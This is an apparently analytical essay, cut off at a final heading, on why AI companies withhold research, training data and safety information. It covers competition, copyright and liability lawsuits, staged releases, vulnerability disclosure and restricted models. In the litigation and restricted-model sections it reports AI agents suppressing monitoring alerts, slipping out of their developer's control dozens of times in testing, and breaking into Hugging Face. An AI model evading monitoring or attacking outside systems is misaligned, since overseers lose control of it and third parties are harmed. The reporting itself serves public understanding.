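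Where people went after leaving is evidence against the publication rules being the main cause. In the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, none of which is known for publishing its best training methods. Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons, including cash offers, low morale, frustration over Google's place in the AI race and the chance to own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before they go public. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and suddenly had to build products. Those employees may have seen the publication rules as one sign of this shift.

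Withholding research from competitors can't protect everything a company knows, because researchers who change employers take their experience with them, even if they reveal no specific secrets. A company that drives scientists away by restricting their papers may lose some of the knowledge it wanted to protect.

### Why patents do not solve the problem

Patents are supposed to let a company publish and still profit. An inventor publicly describes an invention and in return can stop others from using it, usually for up to twenty years. This works well for drugs because a drug is usually a specific molecule. A competitor has to sell the same molecule to copy it, and a laboratory can detect the copy by analysing the pill. In the article by 许, Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, says that drug companies can patent the findings they publish, while AI companies often gain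 little from disclosing a technical advance.

Training methods are hard to protect with patents. A rival uses the method inside its own data centre, and the finished model may show no sign of it, so the patent holder might never discover the copying. The method may also have many close variants, some of which fall outside the patent. Courts and patent offices are wary of granting rights over mathematical ideas as such, and much of a model's quality comes from data mixtures and accumulated know-how that would be awkward to patent. A company that applies for a patent also has to publish the method, which gives rivals the instructions whether or not it can enforce its rights.

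Google patented parts of the Transformer. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, says in the same article that nobody has paid Google for it. That might be partly Google's choice, since companies often hold patents to defend themselves and never demand fees. The patents did not stop competitors from building large businesses on the design.

Older data also suggest a difference between industries. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi found the retreat from science across a broad range of industries, with biotechnology as a possible exception. Strong patents would help explain that exception, but so would biotechnology companies' need for published evidence to convince doctors and regulators.

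### Companies that still release their models

Competition does not make every company secretive. For years, Meta gave away models that cost a fortune to train. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described as a pivot from its earlier strategy. But in August it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a family of small models trained on Muse Spark's outputs, and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 as well.

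Meta kept that promise in October with Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) says that the licence has limited commercial terms but lets many developers use the model for free. By then Meta had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, but kept it closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance.

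That fits the competition account quite well. OpenAI or Google would learn less from a model that is behind their own, so Meta gives up less by releasing it and gains users. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explains it differently. In an August essay, he argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that American open models need to beat Chinese ones. He may well believe this, but the argument seems to apply to Muse Wonder too.

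Kitson also reports that Meta had published no performance figures for Muse Wonder. Test scores reveal little about how a model was built, so outsiders have more reason to read their absence as bad news. Meta may have an innocent explanation, such as unfinished testing.

Chinese developers are a harder test of the claim that competition leads developers to withhold research, because some of them have released models close to the frontier. One of these developers, DeepSeek, has also described its methods in detail, even though much of this information was useful to competitors. Its December 2024 technical report on V3 gave the model's size, design and amount of training text, and its paper on R1 a month later explained how reinforcement learning had improved the model's reasoning.

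A Chinese company trying to catch up with American rivals has good reasons to release its models' weights and publish detailed papers. It has to win over customers who already use an American model, and some foreign customers who won't send their data to its servers will run its model on their own. Detailed papers also help a little-known laboratory establish its reputation and attract staff. The strategy seems to have worked. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* notes that models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu took a large share of downloads on Hugging Face while Meta's Llama stalled, and it describes Meta's return to open weights as a response. Competition has therefore made companies in this part of the market more open.

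The effect of competition depends on a company's market position and what it sells. A leader that charges for access to its model has a lot to lose by releasing it. A challenger, or a company like Meta that makes its money from advertising, may gain more from wide use of its model. Even these companies usually withhold some details of how they built their models. DeepSeek, for example, has said much less about where its training text came from than about its algorithms.

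### Does competition explain silence about safety?

A competitor can use a training recipe to build a better model, but it can do little with the knowledge that Gemini lost to another model on a test or that a chatbot gave dangerous advice. Disclosing such findings should usually cause a company little competitive harm, and Grossman and Milgrom's argument then implies that companies will either disclose them or appear to be hiding bad results.

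That argument holds only if outsiders know that the company has the information, and with safety tests they often don't. Ronald Dye, another accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that a company can hide bad news under this uncertainty even if disclosure costs nothing, because silence might only mean that it has nothing to report. Nobody outside a developer has a full list of the tests it ran, so a missing result attracts little suspicion. General secrecy about recipes makes bad results even easier to hide, since a company can cite trade secrets to explain an omission that really protects its image.

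DeepMind has reportedly withheld innovations to protect its know-how and unflattering comparisons to protect Gemini's reputation. Both motives are competitive, since a bad result can send customers elsewhere, but only the motive of protecting know-how fits the usual defence that publication would give rivals a valuable secret. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Neither motive explains this well. Perhaps DeepMind worried that OpenAI would respond by publicising flaws in DeepMind's models.

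DeepMind's employment contracts raise the same issue. InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), summarising a Washington Post report, describes London staff who say they have important information about AI but can't share it because they signed a broad promise not to disparage the company. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), the ban on criticism is for life. Google says it doesn't hold people to the ban after they leave. It has revised the contract for new recruits, and researchers want it to amend earlier contracts too. An ordinary confidentiality clause is enough to protect a training recipe, whereas a ban on criticism also covers opinions and embarrassing facts that no competitor could use. The dispute doesn't prove that Google has hidden any particular danger, and it is unclear whether the company could enforce the clause.

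Competition can also delay safety information or reduce its detail without anyone deciding to conceal it. Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and Fortune quoted an AI governance expert who called the report "meager". Careful testing and writing take time, and a company racing to release a model may leave them until afterwards.

Some safety information is commercially sensitive. A full account of how a company trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, or how it monitors its own AI agents, could help a rival build a better product. But a company can usually report how well a safeguard worked without explaining how to build it, so competition is a reason to withhold some details, but not the results.

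Competition doesn't fully determine what AI companies disclose. The best evidence is that companies under similar competitive pressure make very different choices about safety disclosure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta compete for many of the same customers and researchers, and all four disclose little about their training data and compute. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic disclose far more about risks than Google and Meta do.

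## Legal exposure as a reason to withhold

Fear of lawsuits can keep a developer from disclosing facts with little competitive value, including warnings about its own models. For example, a rival might learn a little from a list of the websites where the developer found its training text, but lawyers for the people who wrote that text would learn far more.

### How a published fact becomes evidence

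An American lawsuit starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what the defendant did and why it broke the law. If the alleged facts don't make the claim plausible, the judge dismisses the case. Otherwise it goes on to discovery, when each side must hand over relevant internal documents. A company's public statements matter most before discovery, because the plaintiff may have little else to go on. They are still useful at trial. The rule against hearsay excludes many second-hand statements, but it doesn't stop a plaintiff from using a defendant's own words against it.

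In the copyright case that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, a disclosure in a technical paper helped the plaintiffs obtain much more useful evidence. Anthropic's researchers wrote in the December 2021 paper that "internet books" made up 32% of their training data, and they named the Pile, a public text collection, as a source. The Pile contained about 197,000 pirated books. Three authors cited the paper in their complaint when they sued in 2024. In discovery, they learned that Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries. The settlement covers books from those libraries, not the Pile.

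Plaintiffs can use the data sources a developer names to help prove what it copied. They can also use its warnings about a danger to help show that it knew of the risk, which matters because negligence usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. If a developer's conduct falls short of its promises about safeguards, the gap supports a claim of deception. State attorneys general depend less on published facts than private plaintiffs do, since they can subpoena documents before they sue.

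### Copyright claims over training data

A developer has to copy a text to train a model on it. Copying without permission infringes copyright unless an exception applies, and American developers rely on fair use. Judges decide fair use case by case, weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took and the effect on its market.

In June 2025 two judges in the same California federal court took very different views of how fair use applies to chatbots. In a case authors brought against Anthropic, William Alsup found that training on copyrighted books was legal but that the company had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate websites. Two days later Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but only because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He thought training without permission would be illegal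 in many circumstances, because large numbers of machine-written books could reduce demand for human-written ones. Neither ruling binds other judges, and appeals courts have yet to settle the question for generative AI.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims before trial, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) describes the settlement as the largest known in a US copyright case, and the case as one of dozens brought by copyright owners. Anthropic will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed 91% of them, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

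Some objectors thought the sum too small, and it was small compared with what a jury could have awarded. Damages for infringing a registered work normally start at $750 and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 books that gives

lowest award = 482,000 × $750 ≈ $360 million

highest award = 482,000 × $150,000 ≈ $72 billion.

With a range that wide, a company has good reason not to publish a list from which someone could count the works.

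Alsup's ruling also affects which facts are risky to reveal. If training is legal and piracy is not, a developer can safely say that it used books but cannot safely say where it got them. Wan and colleagues' 2025 Transparency Index gave developers points for this riskier kind of disclosure, namely identifying the five largest sources of each kind of data, such as public, licensed or synthetic data. On Chhabria's view, even admitting to the use of books could be legally risky.

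### Did the lawsuits make companies hide their data?

Developers began withholding details about their data before the main lawsuits were filed, and they disclosed less as the suits multiplied. OpenAI declined to name GPT-3's two book collections in 2020, three years before authors first sued it. The vague wording gave it little protection. In June 2023, lawyers for two novelists used the sizes given in the GPT-3 paper to estimate that the larger collection held about 294,000 titles, and argued that only pirate libraries offered that many.

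By then OpenAI had published its GPT-4 report, which named no data sources. Programmers and artists had already sued over other AI systems, so OpenAI may have expected the authors' suits. But it also withheld GPT-4's size and hardware, which would be of little use to a copyright plaintiff.

The timing looks more suspicious at Meta. Its February 2023 paper on the first Llama model named the pirated part of the Pile as a source. Writers quoted the paper when they sued Meta that July. Eleven days later, Meta released Llama 2 with a paper that described its training data only as a new mix of publicly available data. Eleven days is probably too short for that lawsuit to have caused the change, but Meta's lawyers could easily have seen the legal risk before the suit.

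Court papers unsealed in the case in January 2025 provide much stronger evidence than the coincidence of dates. They include an internal Meta email about training Llama 3 on Library Genesis, a pirate library. One condition for using the library was that Meta would not publicly cite it as a source. The email also raised the concern that press coverage could weaken Meta's position with regulators, so fear of being sued may not have been the only motive. Still, it shows that Meta decided to hide a source because the source was legally doubtful.

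The Transparency Index can't show whether data disclosure fell as the suits grew, because its 2025 edition introduced new indicators on how companies acquire data. Its first edition, in October 2023, had already found every company opaque about training data. The 2024 edition is better evidence, because companies' new disclosures for it mainly concerned human labour, computing power and rules for users. Disclosure of data sources improved less, even though computing figures are at least as useful to competitors.

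DeepSeek describes its algorithms freely but says little about its training text. Legal exposure also explains this better than competition does, although a good data mixture is a trade secret too, and a long list of sources is tedious to compile. The legal explanation fits IBM as well, the company most open about its data. IBM promises to cover certain copyright claims against customers who use its models, which would be reckless if it had serious doubts about the data.

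Lawsuits therefore probably explain much of the secrecy about where training data came from, but they explain very little of the secrecy about compute, parameter counts or hardware.

### Warnings that become evidence

Anthropic warned investors in the October 2026 prospectus for its initial public offering that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (reported in Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also warned that its public statements about such risks "may be used against us in litigation" (quoted in Chakravorti, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, 2026).

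Anthropic had to publish both warnings if they were important to investors, because omitting a serious known risk from a prospectus can itself lead to a lawsuit. A company has no such duty when it publishes a blog post or research paper, so a cautious lawyer is more likely to persuade it to leave a warning out.

Three weeks later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and was testing them in a flawed environment. As evidence of what OpenAI knew, Bonta cites the company's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which it has made for nearly a decade.

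Bonta alleges a public nuisance, and what OpenAI knew matters to that claim. In an earlier California nuisance case, over lead paint, the court required proof that manufacturers had known of the hazard when they promoted the paint for use in homes. Bonta also alleges unfair business practices, and OpenAI's reassurances are more useful for that claim than its warnings. The company had said that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, which Bonta calls misleading.

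California's lawsuit also used OpenAI's later disclosures against it. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and a research report published a month later that found more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it had been transparent since the attack.

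A company could reasonably conclude that any safeguard failure it reports will be cited in the next complaint. But OpenAI could not have avoided the suit by staying quiet, because Hugging Face already knew about the attack and Bonta's office could demand documents. The most damaging figure in the complaint, that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, came from what the company told Bonta's office, not from a blog post.

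In an antitrust suit filed in September 2026, chatbot subscribers treat AI executives' public statements as part of the alleged offence. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind said publicly the same day that they agreed with him. Within a week, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued on behalf of subscribers nationwide, arguing that the rivals had agreed to give customers slower progress than competition would have produced.

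Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories meant this as a reason for governments to act, but the plaintiffs say it shows that coordination had begun months before the essay.

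The claim looks weak if public statements are all the plaintiffs have. Companies can legally act alike without an agreement, and praising a proposal falls well short of promising to carry it out. US law also broadly protects companies' joint requests for government regulation. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself or lobby for an exemption. However, even a weak suit costs money to defend, and antitrust plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses. Holding these discussions in private would probably look worse to a court, so the safest course for a company's lawyers is to discourage joint statements about safety altogether.

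### When silence creates liability

A product maker can be liable for failing to warn users about a danger it knew of or should have known of. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, draws on this idea. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses them of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT, suppressing internal safety warnings and falsely assuring users that the product was safe. The claims include negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, with civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

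These are allegations, and courts are still working out how product law applies to chatbots. But if the state proves them, OpenAI's silence will have hurt it more than a warning would have. In California, Bonta makes a related accusation, that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material and redacted messages but refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

Partial disclosure carries its own risk, because a true statement can mislead by what it leaves out. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over pure silence under the main federal rule against misleading statements, but can sue over half-truths. Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests and its model fails one. Publishing only the nine good results could mislead investors, whereas publishing nothing might be lawful if no other rule requires disclosure. The developer is therefore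 safest publishing all ten results or none, and publishing none takes less work. However, consumer and product law can require disclosure when users are in danger.

A company can also avoid damaging knowledge by not looking for it. If a failed test will become evidence of what the company knew, its lawyers may prefer that nobody run the test. Liability for what a company "should have known" is meant to prevent this, but a plaintiff will find it much harder to prove what a missing test would have found than to quote an actual result.

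### What shareholder lawsuits did to disclosure

Nobody has measured how lawsuits affect disclosure by AI developers. Corporate finance researchers have studied the question for decades in companies whose shareholders might sue, and have found both increases and decreases in disclosure.

Douglas Skinner's *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994) followed 93 Nasdaq companies from 1981 to 1990. When quarterly earnings were going to be very disappointing, the companies warned investors about 25% of the time. They gave early notice of other results less than 10% of the time. Skinner suggested that fear of lawsuits was one reason, because investors who buy shares while a company is hiding bad news can claim the amount they overpaid. If the news would lower the share price by $10 and investors buy a million shares a week, each week of silence can add as much as $10 million in damages.

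In a 1997 study, Skinner found that early warnings were more common in quarters that led to lawsuits, probably because the worst news prompts both a warning and a suit. He also found some evidence that companies that disclosed sooner settled for less.

Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (2009) that companies gave investors less information after being sued over their disclosures, especially less of the kind that could later get them into trouble. They examined companies before and after 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005. The comparison can't fully isolate the lawsuit's effect, since a company that has just been sued has often had other upheavals.

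*Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (2018), by Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang, uses a better method for identifying cause. From 1989, 23 American states passed laws that made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf, by requiring shareholders to ask the board to act first. Because the states did this at different times, the paper compares companies newly covered by such a law with companies that were not. The newly covered companies issued more earnings forecasts and more voluntary announcements, and wrote longer discussions of their results. The effect came mainly from companies that had faced a higher risk of being sued.

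That suggests lawsuits suppress disclosure, but Joel Houston and colleagues (2019) found the opposite when they studied three other legal changes. Companies issued fewer forecasts when the risk of litigation fell and more when it rose, mostly because of changes in forecasts of bad news.

The studies probably disagree largely because they examined different types of information. Skinner's work and that of Houston and colleagues found that legal risk leads companies to disclose bad news, which usually becomes public anyway and does more damage the longer a company hides it. Rogers and Van Buskirk, and separately Bourveau and colleagues, found that legal risk discourages a broader range of voluntary statements, many of which a company can decline to make. Bourveau's group also studied a different kind of lawsuit, brought on the company's behalf rather than by investors who had overpaid.

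### Which information suffers most

Applied to AI, this reasoning suggests that legal exposure discourages developers from disclosing their training data sources more than anything else. By the time a developer sells a model, it has already copied the data. Naming the sources won't reduce the damages, and the data's owners may never find out if the developer stays quiet, so Skinner's reason for early disclosure hardly applies.

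Specific promises and forecasts are probably the next most likely to be withheld. A company that says it will monitor every agent, or that the chance of a serious accident is low, gives a future plaintiff a sentence to quote, so its lawyers will prefer wording too vague to be false. Companies are probably less likely to withhold warnings about a danger that users face now, because an early warning can prevent injuries and so reduce claims. They are probably least likely to withhold reports of incidents that outsiders have already noticed, except for the parts that explain what staff knew beforehand.

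Legal protection can lead companies to disclose more. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour that protects many company forecasts that turn out wrong, if they came with meaningful warnings. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) studied 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies and found that more of them issued forecasts in the year after the law passed, with the largest changes where the risk of lawsuits had been highest. But the companies in Rogers and Van Buskirk's study disclosed less despite the same protection. The safe harbour also excludes initial public offerings, so it doesn't cover Anthropic's prospectus.

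American medicine has a closer model for safety incidents. Under a 2005 federal law, hospitals can send analyses of their errors to patient safety organisations, and patients' lawyers generally can't obtain those analyses, though the patient's medical record remains available as evidence. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's analysis of what went wrong but not the underlying logs. If the logs were protected too, a company could shield its misconduct by reporting it. Such analyses usually stay confidential, which helps engineers learn from accidents but does little for outside scrutiny.

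Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering some safety conversations. Congress has given research joint ventures a comparable protection since 1984, letting them limit the antitrust damages they face by notifying the government. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. A waiver limited to published safety standards would answer part of Hawley's worry about collusion, since customers could see what the companies had agreed to.

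These protections would do little for training data, because the disclosed fact, that a company copied a work, is the basis of the claim. Even if authors couldn't use a published list of books in court, they could learn from it whose books the company had copied and then look for other proof. A clear ruling on fair use, or a licensing system that paid authors automatically, would remove more of the reason for secrecy. For now, laws such as California's training-data statute require companies to describe their data publicly while copyright owners are looking for grounds to sue.

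## Security and misuse as reasons to withhold

OpenAI also cited safety when it withheld the details of GPT-4. A company that cites safety or security may have any of several dangers in mind, and each justifies withholding different information. Someone could use the information to do harm, for example by breaking into a hospital's computers. A rival company or a foreign state could use it to build an equally capable model. Or intruders could use it to get into the developer's own systems.

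| Information | Could it help someone do harm? | Could it help rivals or states copy the model? | Could it expose the developer's systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | yes, because users can train away the safeguards | yes, completely | hardly |
| Training methods | only groups that can train a large model | yes | hardly |
| Flaws that a model has found in software or cryptography | yes, until someone fixes them | hardly | only if the developer uses the affected system |
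| Safety test results | scores hardly, working attack instructions a lot | hardly | yes, if they show how to evade its monitoring |

Outsiders can check a developer's fear of misuse more easily than its fear of copying, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary competitive motive. For misuse, they can ask who could use a particular fact to do harm and what it would take to stop them.

### The staged release of GPT-2

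In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with up to 1.5 billion parameters that could continue an opening sentence or two for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. The company withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights because it feared that people would mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. OpenAI called this an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some other researchers could rebuild the model.

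OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement. Before the full release, it shared the full model with four research partners. OpenAI reported in August that, in a Cornell University study, 72% of readers in one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the best GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train the model to write propaganda for their cause.

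OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but said this was too low for the detector to work on its own. If 100 of 10,000 articles were machine-written and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, it would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human ones. About five in six flagged articles would therefore be human-written.

When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted that it couldn't know of every threat. The Cornell results also made the release easier to justify, because readers had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public.

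Withholding GPT-2 became less effective as others replicated it. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI they had done so, and two master's students at Brown University published their version. Another researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he would release a replica in defiance of OpenAI but changed his mind after talking to the company and others, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

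Many specialists in language models complained that OpenAI had no reason to withhold the full GPT-2 model except to attract media attention, as Howard (2019) summarised in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. The digital-rights group EFF pointed out that journalists had tried the full model before academics could, and that OpenAI had published a list of dangers but no rigorous assessment of them. CSET found that people working on AI policy were much more favourable, even if they didn't think GPT-2 was especially dangerous.

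Opinion was still divided in August, when MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) collected reactions. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, said withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own text. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the delay had achieved little because the model was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the delay for a similar reason, saying the field would need examples of how to handle riskier research.

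The lack of known misuse doesn't show whether OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2, since nobody knows what would have happened if it had released the full model in February 2019. But the company overestimated how soon such a model would cause serious trouble. Willison (2024) notes in *GPT-2 five years later* that by 2024 anyone could train a similar model for about $20. He quotes a retrospective in which Clark wrote that harms predicted from a good understanding of the technology do eventually occur, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting their timing, scale and severity.

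A staged release also depends on keeping the weights secure until they are published. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

Both sides of the GPT-2 debate borrowed their arguments from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually helps people fix it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether computer security was a good guide to AI.

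Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and wouldn't have obtained it anyway. Publishing therefore matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what a developer publishes. Weights mainly help people who can't afford to train a model, and code helps people with modest skills, since experts could write it from the paper. An original insight helps the experts who had nearly found it.

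Publication helps defenders if they didn't know about the problem, and if it gets more people working on it. They also need a fix that works and can reach everyone at risk. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the patch to millions of machines. A paper on how to make a dangerous virus may leave defenders without a comparable fix, because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that the balance in biology can favour publication where a treatment is feasible, so even within one field, whether to publish depends on the finding.

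Flaws in locks also have to be fixed one building at a time. In 2003, a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's master-key system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that many misuses of AI exploit weaknesses that, like those in physical locks, are harder to fix than software flaws. For instance, criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no update can stop people from recognising each other by voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. They didn't weigh the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and the ability to hold laboratories to account.

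AI has changed which attackers benefit from published security findings. An attacker with a good coding model needs less skill to turn a published finding into a working attack, which makes publication riskier. The same model may also help the attacker find the flaw without the publication, so secrecy delays attacks for less time.

### Publishing software flaws after a delay

Many researchers who find a software flaw tell the maker privately and publish the details later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to fix the flaw and generally publishes after that even if there is no fix. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team usually waits another 30 days so that users can install the update. Without a deadline, a maker could leave the flaw unfixed for as long as nobody else knew about it.

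In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the 90-day disclosure deadline expires. It withholds the technical details until later.

OpenAI had described GPT-2's release as "responsible disclosure", the usual name for this practice. EFF objected that responsible disclosure always ends in publication, whereas OpenAI had given no date. It also objected that no software maker could fix society's exposure to fake text. OpenAI did publish everything needed to run the model by the end of the year, so EFF's fear of indefinite secrecy proved wrong in this case. But its second objection still applies to many AI risks, because delaying publication when nobody is working on a fix only postpones the problem.

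### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

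The government had already caused some confusion. Three days earlier, three US agencies had jointly said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). On the same day, one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption (The Korea Herald, 2026, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*). Both descriptions could be accurate if the attacks are not yet practical but may become so. Neither the companies nor the government has said whether the findings break the affected standards or only weaken some of the assumptions behind them, according to Johnson's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026).

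Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that this silence also does harm. Outside experts had to guess which algorithms were at risk, and their guesses spread quickly online. As Soghoian understands it, those who had been briefed were sworn to secrecy. Frightened organisations may rush to replace their encryption without enough testing, which would cost more than a planned change and could take important systems offline.

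There is still a good argument for delay. Replacing cryptography takes much longer than patching a program, because banks, websites and equipment makers all have to change. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to finish replacing it in their own systems, even though they know exactly what is wrong. Naming an algorithm could also help an attacker more than naming a software product. A large program may contain hundreds of undiscovered flaws, so knowing its name helps little, but a state with good mathematicians and strong AI would know where to concentrate if it had the name of an algorithm.

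Defenders also need that name to decide which systems to replace first. The companies answer that everyone should move to the new standards anyway, which works as general advice but doesn't help an organisation that can replace only a few systems this year.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking results. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green's discussion of earlier, published attacks, explains that a complete attack is easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A result that only speeds up an attack is harder to verify. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement. Outsiders can neither run code nor examine a proof for the December findings.

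The government's part in the decision adds another possible motive for withholding. The NSA protects American systems but also breaks other countries' codes, so it may have reasons other than protecting the public to prefer secrecy. The United States has a process for deciding whether to reveal flaws the government finds, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover mathematical attacks.

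### Restricted and unreleased models

A developer can also let people use a model without giving everyone its most dangerous abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders of critical software a head start. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, notes that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. 9to5Mac reports that Project Glasswing later grew to around 200 organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements.

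Anthropic said it would release models of this class to everyone once it had stronger safeguards, and it did so two months after the preview. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) introduces two versions of the same model. Anyone could use Fable, which passed some risky requests to a weaker model. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of defenders. By November, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the less restricted version, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

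The US government has also restricted access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and that Anthropic restored it for some American organisations after the US lifted export controls. Such controls address the fear that foreign states will gain a capability, which a company may not address by choosing its customers.

OpenAI took a similar approach in September, at first giving only trusted testers access to its Astra model's strongest cybersecurity abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares at the time, and had to persuade investors that their businesses were growing and convince governments that their models were safe. Restricting a model reduces sales, which suggests the concern is sincere, but it also signals to investors that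 the company has something powerful.

Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI want to go further and stop releasing frontier models altogether. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources described internal models far more powerful than those on sale. Withholding these models would prevent customers from misusing them, but it wouldn't protect anyone if the models themselves misbehaved. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on unreleased models.

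Outsiders would also learn less about a model that was never released, because there would be no launch to prompt a system card and no customers to find problems the company missed.

### Is security a reason or a pretext?

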